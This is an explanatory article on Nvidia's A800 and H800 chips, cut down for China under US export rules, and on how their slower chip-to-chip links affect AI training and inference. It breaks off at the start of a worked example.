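# The A800, H800 and other AI chips cut down for China: what slower chip-to-chip links cost

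## What the A800 and H800 are and why AI chips need fast links

The A800 and H800 are AI chips that the American company Nvidia made for the Chinese market in 2022 and 2023. Each is an export variant, a flagship chip altered to fall below the limits of a US export rule. The A800 is a modified A100, and the H800 is a modified H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time. In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of chips that combined fast computing with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and left the speed of AI calculation unchanged. A Chinese distributor advertised the A800 with a chip-to-chip rate of 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s), against 600 for the A100 (Lee, *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, 2022). Nvidia cut the H800's rate more, from 900 GB/s to 400, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by Zhao, Deng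 and colleagues at DeepSeek. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

The H100 and H800 did AI arithmetic at almost the same speed, but US law let Nvidia sell only the H800 in China. Lenovo's product guide, *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs*, lists just two differences between them. One is the speed of NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between chips in the same server. The other is the speed of calculation with 64-bit numbers, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for AI. How much a Chinese buyer lost therefore depends mostly on how heavily their AI work uses NVLink.

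### Computing, memory and links

An AI language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. To run the model, a computer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and multiplies that list by the parameters of each layer in turn. An accelerator is a chip that performs many thousands of these multiplications at once. The A100 and H100 are graphics processing units (GPUs), one kind of accelerator.

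Three speeds determine how fast an accelerator does this work, and *All About Rooflines*, a tutorial from the JAX software project, gives figures for the H100. The first is computing speed, at most about 989 trillion operations per second, of which the chip can usually reach 80 to 85 per cent. The second is memory bandwidth, the rate at which numbers move between the chip's memory and its calculating units, about 3,350 GB/s. The third is interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips.

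Chipmakers usually quote interconnect bandwidth as a two-way total, the sum of what a chip can send and what it can receive. According to Nvidia's description of the H100's design, each NVLink connection carries 25 GB/s in each direction, and the A100 has 12 connections while the H100 has 18. Their two-way totals are therefore 600 and 900 GB/s, or 300 and 450 GB/s one-way. The H800's 400 GB/s is also a two-way figure, so the chip can send 200 GB/s, of which Zhao and colleagues report achieving about 160.

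Units cause a second confusion, because engineers quote network card speeds in gigabits per second and NVLink speeds in gigabytes per second, a unit eight times larger. A "400G" network card moves 50 GB/s each way, a quarter of what the H800's NVLink can send. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) makes this mistake, giving the H800's NVLink speed as "400Gbps", an eighth of the figure in the other sources.

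### The server and the network beyond it

In Nvidia's description of its HGX H100 platform, eight H100s share a server. Each connects to four switch chips, which let any two H100s exchange data at full NVLink speed. Engineers call such a group of closely linked chips a scale-up domain. A slower scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, connects the servers in a cluster. Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) explains both terms.

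The H800 has slower links than the H100 inside a server, but its links between servers are just as fast. Zhao and colleagues write that each of their H800 servers has eight 400-gigabit InfiniBand cards "to compensate" for the slower NVLink. But the manual for Nvidia's H100 server also lists eight InfiniBand cards of that model, one for each GPU. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-GPU Japanese cluster of H100s that also has eight 400-gigabit ports per server, using Ethernet instead of InfiniBand.

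Dividing the H100's computing speed by the speed of each route gives the number of operations the chip could perform in the time one byte takes to arrive. The H800 row assumes that the H800 calculates as fast as the H100.

| Route | Speed, one-way for links | Operations per byte moved |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own memory | 3,350 GB/s | about 300 |
| NVLink on an H100 | 450 GB/s | about 2,200 |
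| NVLink on an H800 | 200 GB/s | about 4,900 |
| One 400-gigabit network card | 50 GB/s | about 19,800 |

A program that does less arithmetic per byte than the last column shows will leave the chip's calculating units idle part of the time. Cutting the H800's NVLink speed more than doubled the arithmetic a program must do for each byte sent over NVLink to keep those units busy. NVLink was still four times as fast as the network card.

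### Why a large model needs many chips

Link speed matters because training a large model takes more memory than one chip has. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for every parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for its gradient (the direction and size of the next correction), and twelve for records that the training algorithm keeps. Even a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, then needs 112 GB, as Xu, Shafi and colleagues note in *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025). The larger version of the A100 holds 80 GB. At the same rate, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would fill more than 130 such chips, not counting the memory needed for the text being processed.

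The other reason to train a model on many chips is time. Konishi and colleagues give the example of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that took 384 A100s three and a half months to train, or 1.08 million chip-hours. A single chip with enough memory would have needed about 123 years.

### Four ways to split the work

Engineers divide a model over many chips in four main ways, and each puts a different load on the links.

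In data parallelism, every chip or group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. As Xu and colleagues describe, the chips pool their gradients at each training step, average them and send the averages back, so that all copies change in the same way. For the 7-billion-parameter model, with two bytes per gradient, each copy contributes 14 GB per step, but the exchange happens only once per step and can overlap with the calculation that produces the gradients. A refinement called ZeRO saves memory by dividing the gradients, the optimizer's records and, in its fullest form, the parameters among the chips. That fullest form sends one and a half times as much data as ordinary data parallelism.

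Tensor parallelism splits each layer's parameters across several chips. Each chip multiplies by its own share to get a partial result, and the chips then add their results together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this exchange follows every layer, so it needs both high bandwidth and short delays. The chips can do little else while the data travels, because the next calculation needs the sum. Engineers therefore normally keep tensor parallelism within a single server, where the chips communicate over NVLink. As a result, a cut in NVLink speed affects tensor parallelism most.

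Pipeline parallelism divides a model into stages, each a run of consecutive layers on its own chip. Each chip passes its results to the next, which requires little traffic. DeepSeek-V3 represents a token at each layer as roughly 7,000 numbers, or 14 kilobytes at two bytes each. With eight stages, these numbers cross a link seven times on their way through the model, whereas tensor parallelism would require all the chips in the group to exchange data in each of the 61 layers. The drawback of a pipeline is idle time at its ends, since the last stage has nothing to do until the first results reach it.

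Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative blocks of parameters ("experts"), and each token uses only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in a layer and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that all tokens share, so a token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. At each of these layers, every token has to be sent to its experts and the results sent back. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) nonetheless finds that expert parallelism needs far less communication than tensor parallelism. Adding chips adds traffic in tensor parallelism because every chip needs the result for every token, whereas expert parallelism sends a token to a fixed number of experts however many chips there are. However, a large model's experts are spread over several servers, so much of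 the traffic runs over the scale-out network.

Large training runs combine these methods. A typical arrangement uses tensor parallelism inside each server and pipeline parallelism between servers, as in the example used by *Charon* (2026), a simulator of training and inference. The H800 clusters in *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* follow the same pattern, with data parallelism also crossing the network. Developers can choose other arrangements, which is the main reason it is hard to tell from a specification sheet how much a slow link will slow training. Zhao and colleagues avoided tensor parallelism when they trained DeepSeek-V3, because they judged it inefficient at the H800's NVLink speed, and relied on pipeline and expert parallelism.

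Engineers can also use scheduling to work around a slow link. If a chip has other calculations to do while data is in transit, the transfer adds no time unless it takes longer than those calculations. Training on the H800 therefore need not take anywhere near 56 per cent longer than on the H100, even though the H800 has 56 per cent less NVLink bandwidth.

### Training and inference

The above applies to training, which sets a model's parameters. In each step, the chips run a large batch of text through the model, work backwards through the layers to find the gradients, and update the parameters. Hundreds or thousands of chips repeat this in sync for weeks, so a delay on one link can hold up the other chips.

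Inference means running a trained model to answer users, and it involves no exchange of gradients. The model produces its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must read parameters from memory, along with stored results for all the text so far. It does little arithmetic with each number it reads, so Zhao and colleagues name memory access as the main bottleneck in this phase. Nvidia did not cut memory bandwidth to make the H800. Lenovo lists 2 terabytes per second for the plug-in card version, the same figure Nvidia gave for the equivalent H100 card.

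Links do limit inference once a model spreads over many chips. Zhao and colleagues work out a ceiling for a model like DeepSeek-V3 with one expert on each chip and 32 tokens per chip at a time. Each token goes out to nine experts at one byte per number and comes back at two, so a layer moves

3 bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ≈ 6 million bytes.

At 50 GB/s this takes 121 microseconds. If two batches take turns, one calculating while the other communicates, each layer takes 242 microseconds and all 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds. A user could then receive at most 67 tokens per second. This calculation is idealised, and real systems run slower. The 50 GB/s is the speed of the InfiniBand card, and DeepSeek sends this traffic entirely through those cards when it serves users. An H100 server has the same cards, so it has the same 50 GB/s limit. NVLink matters more where engineers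 use tensor parallelism to shorten the wait for each token, as DeepSeek sometimes does in inference.

### Measuring what a buyer gets

Peak computing speed is a poor guide to the value of a cluster, since chips spend part of their time waiting for memory, for links or for one another. The usual correction is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of peak speed that a training run turns into useful model arithmetic:

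MFU = (operations the model needs per token × tokens processed per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip).

DeepSeek-V3 needs about 250 billion operations per token in training. If 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, trained it at 1.5 million tokens per second, their MFU would be 38 per cent. Slower links lower MFU if they leave chips idle, but pipeline gaps, small batches and poor software lower it too, so a low MFU alone is not enough to identify the cause. The peak depends on the number format. An H100 calculates about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same run has about half the MFU if the analyst divides by the 8-bit peak.

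Cost-effectiveness goes one step further and asks how much useful computing each dollar buys:

cost-effectiveness = (peak speed × MFU) ÷ cost of the whole system per chip.

The total cost includes servers, network, buildings and electricity as well as the chip. If an export variant has the same peak speed and total cost as the flagship but reaches only nine-tenths of the flagship's MFU, the buyer gets nine-tenths of the computing per dollar. To make up the difference, the total cost would have to be one-tenth lower. If only the chip is discounted, its price must fall by more than one-tenth, because it is only part of the total.

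### Timeline

- October 2022: The United States bars exports to China of chips with both fast computing and fast links.
- November 2022 and March 2023: Nvidia confirms the A800 and then the H800, the second in Nellis and Lee's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* (2023).
- October 2023: New US rules end sales of both chips to China, as Hetzner reported in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (2023).
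- January 2026: The United States eases licensing for the H200, a later chip of the H100's generation, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).
- November 2026: Nvidia announces that it no longer ships licensed data-centre chips of that generation to China, AsiaOne reports.

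## The 2022 rule and the specifications: why makers cut the link speed

The export rule behind the A800 and H800 came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added an entry numbered 3A090 to the US list of controlled goods. Under that entry, a company needed a licence to sell a chip to China if the chip had both of these properties:

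- a total two-way transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more, over all inputs and outputs except those to volatile memory
- a computing score of 4,800 or more, which is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on

BIS later named the computing score total processing performance (TPP). It reviewed most license applications under a "presumption of denial", so in practice Chinese companies could not buy a chip that reached both limits.

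Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work in different number formats on one scale. In the rule's example, a chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both score 4,800. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. Exporters had to use the highest speed in the maker's own manual or brochure. Many AI chips can skip some multiplications by zero, and brochures often quote a doubled speed for this, but BIS did not count the doubling.

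The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992 (312 × 16). Its 8-bit rate is twice as high and gives the same TPP (624 × 8). Its NVLink connections carry 600 GB/s in total. The A100 was 4 per cent over the computing limit and exactly at the transfer limit, before counting any other connection. The H100, with a TPP of about 15,800 and 900 GB/s of NVLink, was far over both.

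Because the entry required both properties, a chip that fell short on either one needed no licence for China, however high its other figure. BIS could have made either property sufficient, as it did in a much lower tier of the same rule, entry 3A991.p, which covers any chip with 8 trillion operations per second *or* 150 GB/s of transfer. That tier's restrictions apply only to sales to countries under US anti-terrorism controls, such as Iran and North Korea.

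### Why BIS added link speed to the test

BIS justified the rule as a whole by citing China's use of AI and supercomputers for faster military decisions, electronic warfare, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and surveillance. These are reasons to restrict powerful computing in general, and none is specific to link speed.

Thea Kendler (2022), then the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, came closer to explaining it in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*. She described the restricted chips as ones that compute very fast "and are also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips". The briefing stressed that BIS had drawn its measures narrowly, to spare ordinary trade. Including link speed helps keep the rule narrow, because a chip needs very fast links mainly when it works in a large group. A graphics card for video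 games may calculate quickly but has little use for a 600 GB/s connection to other cards, so a rule that requires both fast computing and fast links doesn't restrict it. This was probably BIS's reasoning, though that is an inference from Kendler's remarks.

The briefing also cited a broader aim set out by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, who had called for the United States to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A narrow test serves that aim poorly if a maker can alter its best chip to fall just outside the limits.

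Officials apparently thought that nobody could do this quickly. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described their thinking in *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to a subcommittee of the House Science Committee. He cited unnamed government sources. The officials knew that the limits would stop sales of the A100 and H100, and they expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. They considered that Nvidia might make a chip for China that exceeded only one of the two limits, but they assumed it would have to develop that chip from scratch, which normally takes several years. Nvidia confirmed the A800 about a month after the rule came out.

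### Cutting links instead of computing

Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to hurry. A questioner at the briefing told Kendler that, several weeks before the rule, BIS had sent letters to Nvidia and its rival AMD requiring licences for the A100, the H100, and AMD's MI250 and MI250X. Kendler declined to comment on the letters. Nvidia told investors in August 2022 that the new requirement could affect about $400 million of the sales it expected in China that quarter. Demand then grew quickly. Allen puts Nvidia's sales to China at more than $9 billion in the year to 31 October 2023, a total that includes products other than the A800 and H800.

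To sell a modified chip without a licence, Nvidia had to bring either its computing speed or its link speed below the limit. For the H100, slowing the links was the easy choice because it let Nvidia keep all of the computing speed. Getting the chip's TPP under 4,800 would have meant removing about 70 per cent of that speed, leaving it slightly slower than an A100.

The A100 was closer to the computing limit, so Nvidia could have made it legal by removing about 4 per cent of its computing speed and leaving NVLink alone. Such a chip would have been at most about 4 per cent slower on any task. Nvidia instead cut the A800's NVLink bandwidth by a third, which doesn't slow a job that fits on one chip but may slow a job that relies heavily on tensor parallelism by more than 4 per cent. The specifications don't show why Nvidia chose to do this. Cutting the bandwidth let the company advertise the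 A800 with the same 312 trillion operations per second as the A100, and the same method would work for the H100, which was about to go on sale.

Allen explains that Nvidia designs its chips with spare parts so that a manufacturing defect in one part need not ruin the whole chip. Nvidia can therefore modify a chip after it is made. To make the A800, it blew fuses on A100s to reduce their link speed and left their processing power unchanged, which required no new design or production line.

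Entry 3A090 covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher transfer rate, so turning off links with a software setting that customers could reverse would not have exempted a chip. Nvidia told Reuters in November 2022 that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

### Why 400 GB/s

The limit was 600 GB/s, but Nvidia cut NVLink to 400, partly because the rule also counted other connections. It covered "all inputs and outputs" except those to volatile memory. On a plain reading, that includes PCIe, the standard link between each chip and the server's main processor and other devices. Lenovo lists PCIe at 64 GB/s on the A800 and 128 GB/s on the H800.

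Each NVLink connection runs at 50 GB/s, so Nvidia could lower the total speed only in steps of 50 GB/s. The table shows the total in GB/s for each number of connections.

| NVLink connections left on | NVLink alone | With the A100's PCIe | With the H100's PCIe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 600 | 664 | 728 |
| 11 | 550 | 614 | 678 |
| 10 | 500 | 564 | 628 |
| 9 | 450 | 514 | 578 |
| 8 | 400 | 464 | 528 |

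An A100 with 10 connections would have been legal, and so would an H100 with nine. Nvidia left eight on both, cutting 100 GB/s more than the rule required from the A800 and 50 GB/s more from the H800. It may have wanted a safety margin in case BIS read the rule more strictly, or one speed for the whole Chinese range, but these are guesses.

### The four chips compared

The A100, H100 and their variants come in two main form factors. An SXM module sits on a special board, usually with seven others linked through switch chips. A PCIe card plugs into a slot in a more ordinary server, and an NVLink bridge connects it to one other card. PCIe cards use less power than SXM modules and, in the H100's generation, run more slowly.

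| Chip | Form factor | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 64-bit speed, ordinary / matrix units (trillion) | Memory | NVLink, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | SXM | 312 | 9.7 / 19.5 | 80 GB, 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| A800 | SXM | 312 | 9.7 / 19.5 | 80 GB, 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| A100 | PCIe | 312 | 9.7 / 19.5 | 80 GB, 1.9 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| A800 | PCIe | 312 | 9.7 / 19.5 | 80 GB, 1.9 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
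| H100 | SXM | 989 | 34 / 67 | 80 GB, 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | SXM | 989 | 1 / 1 | 80 GB, 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | PCIe | 756 | 26 / 51 | 80 GB, 2 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| H800 | PCIe | 756 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 80 GB, 2 TB/s | 400 GB/s |

The 16-bit speeds are dense figures, half those advertised in the H100 and H800 brochures. A chip's matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

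These figures vary in reliability. The A800 figures come from Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a server maker's product guide, which lists NVLink speed as the only difference from the A100. The H100 figures come from Nvidia's datasheet, and the H800 PCIe figures come from Lenovo. The H800 SXM figures are the least reliable because they come from zrss, a personal blog whose author found no official Nvidia specification and relied on resellers and online videos. However, Zhao and colleagues, who trained DeepSeek-V3 on this version, confirm the NVLink speed and a cut in 64-bit speed.

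Their paper also helps settle conflicting reports of the H800's link speed. Some early press reports gave 300 GB/s, which overstates the cut. Zhao and colleagues give 400 GB/s for the SXM module. Lenovo gives the same figure for the PCIe card, as does Integral System, a reseller that lists the H100 and H800 cards side by side. The lower figure may come from a misunderstanding. Reuters reported in March 2023, citing an industry source, that the H800's transfer rate was about half that of the H100. Half of the H100 PCIe card's 600 GB/s is 300, while half of the SXM module's 900 is 450, which is much closer to 400.

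Mixing form factors causes a larger error. An H800 PCIe card has 24 per cent less 16-bit speed and 40 per cent less memory bandwidth than an H100 SXM module, but so does an H100 PCIe card. Export controls cause none of that gap, so benchmarking an H800 card against an H100 module overstates the rule's effect. The size of the link cut also depends on the form factor. The H800's NVLink is a third slower than the H100's when both are cards and 56 per cent slower when both are modules.

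Even a maker's specifications need checking. Lenovo claims in its H800 guide that the chip has three times the 64-bit speed of the previous generation, but the guide's own table lists 0.8 trillion operations per second, less than a tenth of the A800's speed. Lenovo seems to have reused sales text for the H100 without correcting it.

### What the 64-bit cut meant for simulation

Scientific simulation often needs 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) describes separate units for 64-bit arithmetic in the H100, which suggests how Nvidia could slow simulations without affecting AI work.

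The link-speed test does not explain the cut in 64-bit speed. Even at the H100's full 64-bit speed, the score in that format would be 67 × 64 = 4,288, under 4,800, and only a chip's highest score counts. Zhao and colleagues attribute the reductions in both NVLink and 64-bit speed to "regulatory compliance" but don't name a rule.

A likelier explanation is another part of the October 2022 package, which required a licence for almost any controlled item bound for a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). If the H800 had kept the H100's 64-bit speed, 1,493 SXM modules in that space would have met the definition. With the cut, a cluster reaches the 32-bit limit first, at 2,985 modules, so a Chinese company could build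 one twice as large before it counted as a supercomputer. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s falls between the two numbers. The same reasoning would explain why Nvidia did not cut the A800's 64-bit speed, since it takes more than 5,000 A800s to reach either limit. This explanation is inferred from the rule's text, and Nvidia may have had some other control on 64-bit computing in mind.

The H800 was, on paper, a poor choice for simulating weapons. BIS had named the modelling of nuclear explosions and missiles among its concerns, and the H800 SXM had 97 to 99 per cent less peak 64-bit speed than the H100. But the older A800 lost none of its 64-bit speed. Nvidia's datasheet for a 40 GB workstation version of the A800 lists 9.7 trillion operations per second, the same figure Lenovo gives for the server versions. A Chinese laboratory could legally buy A800s and get ten to twenty times the 64-bit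 speed of an H800.

The loss also depends on the calculation. Many simulations repeatedly multiply a sparse matrix, one that is mostly zeros, by a list of numbers. This takes little arithmetic for each byte the chip reads, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) models such a task at 0.2 operations per byte and finds that an H100 can reach only 0.67 trillion operations per second. An H800 SXM has the same memory bandwidth and can do up to about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so in principle it would run that task just as fast. Simulations that multiply dense matrices would slow down most.

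Software can recover some of the lost speed by building 64-bit results out of many 8-bit operations. In the same paper's model, this lets Nvidia's later B200 multiply dense matrices at up to 1.82 times the H100's native 64-bit speed, compared with 0.60 times using the B200's own 64-bit units. The H800 kept the H100's full 8-bit speed, so it might benefit similarly, but those figures are theoretical upper limits for other chips, and the paper appeared years after legal sales of the H800 ended. Nvidia has since also reduced 64-bit speed for commercial reasons. Its unrestricted B300, built mainly for AI, natively performs only 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second.

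### Intel, AMD and Biren

Intel also released a cut-down version of its Gaudi2 AI processor for China within months of the rule, according to *All In*, an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023). AMD considered Chinese variants of its MI250 and MI300 chips, but the rule changed before the company settled on a plan.

The 2022 rule also affected Biren, a Chinese chip designer, because it covered foreign-made chips if their production relied on US technology. Biren's BR100 has a TPP of 16,384, slightly higher than the H100's, and Biren depended on advanced factories outside China to make it. Like Nvidia, the company kept the computing speed and lowered the chip's stated transfer rate to below 600 GB/s. This worked for about a year. In October 2023, BIS put Biren and another Chinese designer, Moore Threads, on its Entity List, a list of organisations that need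 a licence to receive US technology. That threatened their access to foreign factories regardless of their chips' speed.

### The October 2023 rule

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The A100 has 826 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. Goujon and Kleinhans point out that BIS set the 5.92 limit just below this.

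Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS said it wanted to cover chips that were below the 2022 limits but still useful for training, in effect admitting that the first test had missed them.

The density limit covered small chips that a limit on TPP alone would have missed. If a maker split the H100's design into four smaller chips, each would have a TPP of about 4,000, below the 4,800 limit, but a buyer could connect the four and recover most of the H100's performance. Each would still have the H100's density of about 19, well over the limit of 5.92. In a passage Goujon and Kleinhans quote, BIS said it wanted to prevent buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

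BIS also created a middle band for data-centre chips just under the main limits. It covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A seller must notify BIS before exporting one of these chips to China. The table shows how both rules apply to several chips. Its TPP and density figures come from Goujon and Kleinhans, except in the H800 row, which uses the H100's values on the assumption that they are the same.

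| Chip | TPP | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | Licence | Licence |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 19.45 | No licence | Licence |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Licence | Licence |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | No licence | Licence |
| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | 7.81 | No licence | Licence |
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | No licence | Notification |
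| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 | No licence | No licence |

BIS planned to apply the chip limits after 30 days but brought them into force on 23 October, which left Nvidia and its customers six days to prepare. The new rule also covered Chinese companies abroad, because it required a licence for sales anywhere to any firm whose headquarters or parent company was in a country under a US arms embargo.

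In June 2023, amid reports of tighter limits, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, warned that if its data-centre chips were banned, American industry would permanently lose the chance to compete in one of the world's largest markets. The final rule went further than the company seems to have expected. In *Wafer Wars*, an article by the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) noted that the rule also blocked the L4, a much weaker Nvidia card, because of its density. They wrongly predicted that Nvidia could not design around the new limits and would have to go back to something like the V100. Nvidia went on to sell the H20 in China.

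Goujon and Kleinhans took the speed of the revision as a message to chipmakers not to bother designing fast chips for China, because the rules would be updated to cover them. But former officials told Allen that the administration knew internally by December 2022 that sales of the A800 and H800 would defeat the policy's purpose, and the new rule did not come until October 2023. Patel and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of the two chips to China in the meantime.

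Officials intended the first rule to hold Chinese buyers to the V100, and it failed. Patel and colleagues go further, describing the variants' performance in actual AI applications as "near identical" to that of the originals. They give no measurements to support this, and the rules and specifications cannot confirm it, because the time lost to slower links depends on how engineers arrange each training run.

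## Calculating how much a slower link delays training

Two numbers give a rough estimate of the time an export variant loses. One is f, the share of each training step that the flagship spends sending data over NVLink while its calculating units wait. The other is r, the number of times longer the same transfer takes on the variant. If the flagship's step lasts one unit of time, calculation takes 1 − f of it and transfers take f. The variant calculates just as fast but needs rf for its transfers, so its step takes

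(1 − f) + rf = 1 + f(r − 1).

From the specifications, r, the ratio of the flagship's NVLink bandwidth to the cut-down chip's, is 600 ÷ 400 = 1.5 for the A800 and 900 ÷ 400 = 2.25 for the H800. If NVLink traffic takes 10 per cent of the flagship's step, the A800 needs 5 per cent longer than the A100, and the H800 needs 12.5 per cent longer than the H100. That share of the step, f, is harder to find because it depends on the model and on how engineers split it across chips.

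### Hiding transfers behind calculation

The formula assumes that a chip stops calculating whenever it sends data, which often isn't true. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (Lamy-Poirier, 2021) points out that calculation and communication mostly use separate parts of the machine. If the two overlap perfectly, the total time is however long the slower one takes.

A training step might need 90 seconds of calculation on either chip, plus transfers that take 10 seconds on an H100 and 22.5 on an H800. If the calculation and transfers run one after the other, the step takes 100 seconds on the H100 and 112.5 on the H800. If they overlap perfectly, it takes 90 seconds on both. With perfect overlap, the H800 would be slower only if the transfers took more than 40 seconds on the H100, and so more than 90 on the H800.

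Partial overlap can widen the gap. Suppose that only 10 of the 90 seconds of calculation can run during transfers, because the rest needs data that has not arrived. That hides all 10 seconds of the H100's transfers, so its step takes 90 seconds. The H800 has 12.5 seconds of transfers left, so its step takes 102.5 seconds, which is 14 per cent longer, compared with 12.5 per cent without overlap.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a later model, transfers can overlap fully with calculation if the chip's computing speed divided by its link speed is no higher than the number of operations performed per byte sent. Each time an expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro processes a token, the chips perform 6 × 3,072 × h operations and move 3h bytes, where h is the number of values that represent a token. That makes 6,144 operations per byte.

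The H800's NVLink meets this condition at about 4,900 operations per byte, and the H100's meets it easily at about 2,200, so the H100's extra bandwidth would bring little benefit for this kind of traffic inside a server. The H800's margin is thin, though, and at the 160 GB/s that Zhao and colleagues achieve in practice, its ratio rises to about 6,200, slightly over the limit. Real programs also calculate more slowly than the peak speed used here, which lowers the ratio. A 400-gigabit network card is far over the limit on either machine, at 19,800.

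Overlap also leaves less capacity for calculation, because some of the calculating units on Nvidia's chips have to manage the transfers. When DeepSeek trained V3, up to 20 of each H800's streaming multiprocessors (blocks of calculating units; an H100 module has 132) did this work. *Resource-aware Computation-Communication Overlap for multi-GPU ML Workloads* (2026) describes the progress of transfers as fragile when they compete with calculation for the chip's resources. Giving transfers priority usually helped, but it sometimes slowed calculation by more than it saved.

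Meta's MTIA 300 chip avoids most of this conflict because it has separate circuits for communication. *HCCL* (2026) reports a test in which multiplying large matrices slowed by only about 0.5 per cent while the chip ran 100 transfers back to back.

Communication is hardest to overlap with calculation in tensor parallelism. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* that its exchanges typically cannot overlap with calculation, so the formula without overlap is a reasonable starting point.

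### How much traffic tensor parallelism creates

Suppose eight chips in one server split every layer of a model among them. They process b sequences of text at a time, each s tokens long. The model represents each token as h numbers, called activations, and h is called the model's width.

The chips combine their partial results through an all-reduce, an operation that adds up the results from all the chips and gives every chip the total. In the common ring version, each chip passes data only to its neighbour. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) explains that a ring all-reduce has two stages. With eight chips, partial sums travel round the ring in the first stage until each chip holds the finished total for one-eighth of the numbers. In the second stage, the chips pass these totals round until every chip has all of them. Each chip sends seven-eighths of the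 data in each stage, so in total it sends 1.75 times the size of the data.

The data consists of b·s·h activations at two bytes each, so one all-reduce makes each chip send 1.75 × 2bsh = 3.5bsh bytes. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, describe the standard way of splitting a layer, which needs two all-reduces on the way forward through the model and two on the way back. Each chip therefore sends

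4 × 3.5bsh = 14bsh bytes per layer.

The arithmetic is just as simple to count. A standard layer has about 12h² parameters. For each token, the chips perform two operations per parameter going forward and four going back, which makes 72bsh² operations per layer. Shared among eight chips, that is

72bsh² ÷ 8 = 9bsh² operations per chip.

Dividing the second result by the first gives 9h/14 operations per byte sent. The batch size and sequence length cancel out, leaving only the width, h. Slow links delay wider models less because arithmetic grows with the square of the width, while traffic grows in proportion to it. For h = 12,288, the width of OpenAI's GPT-3, each chip performs about 7,900 operations for every byte it sends.

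This count leaves out the arithmetic of attention scores, which measure how relevant each token is to each other token. In the formula that *YUAN 2.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses for models like GPT-3, this arithmetic adds a fraction s/6h to the total. That is under 3 per cent for GPT-3's sequences of 2,048 tokens. The fraction is much larger for very long sequences, and a slow link then matters less because the extra arithmetic adds no traffic.

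### The A800 and H800 worked through

We can turn these counts into times by assuming that each chip calculates at half its peak speed. Narayanan and colleagues reached 52 per cent of peak when they ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s, and that figure includes time spent on communication. Wu and colleagues estimate 55 per cent for a single chip working on one of their models.

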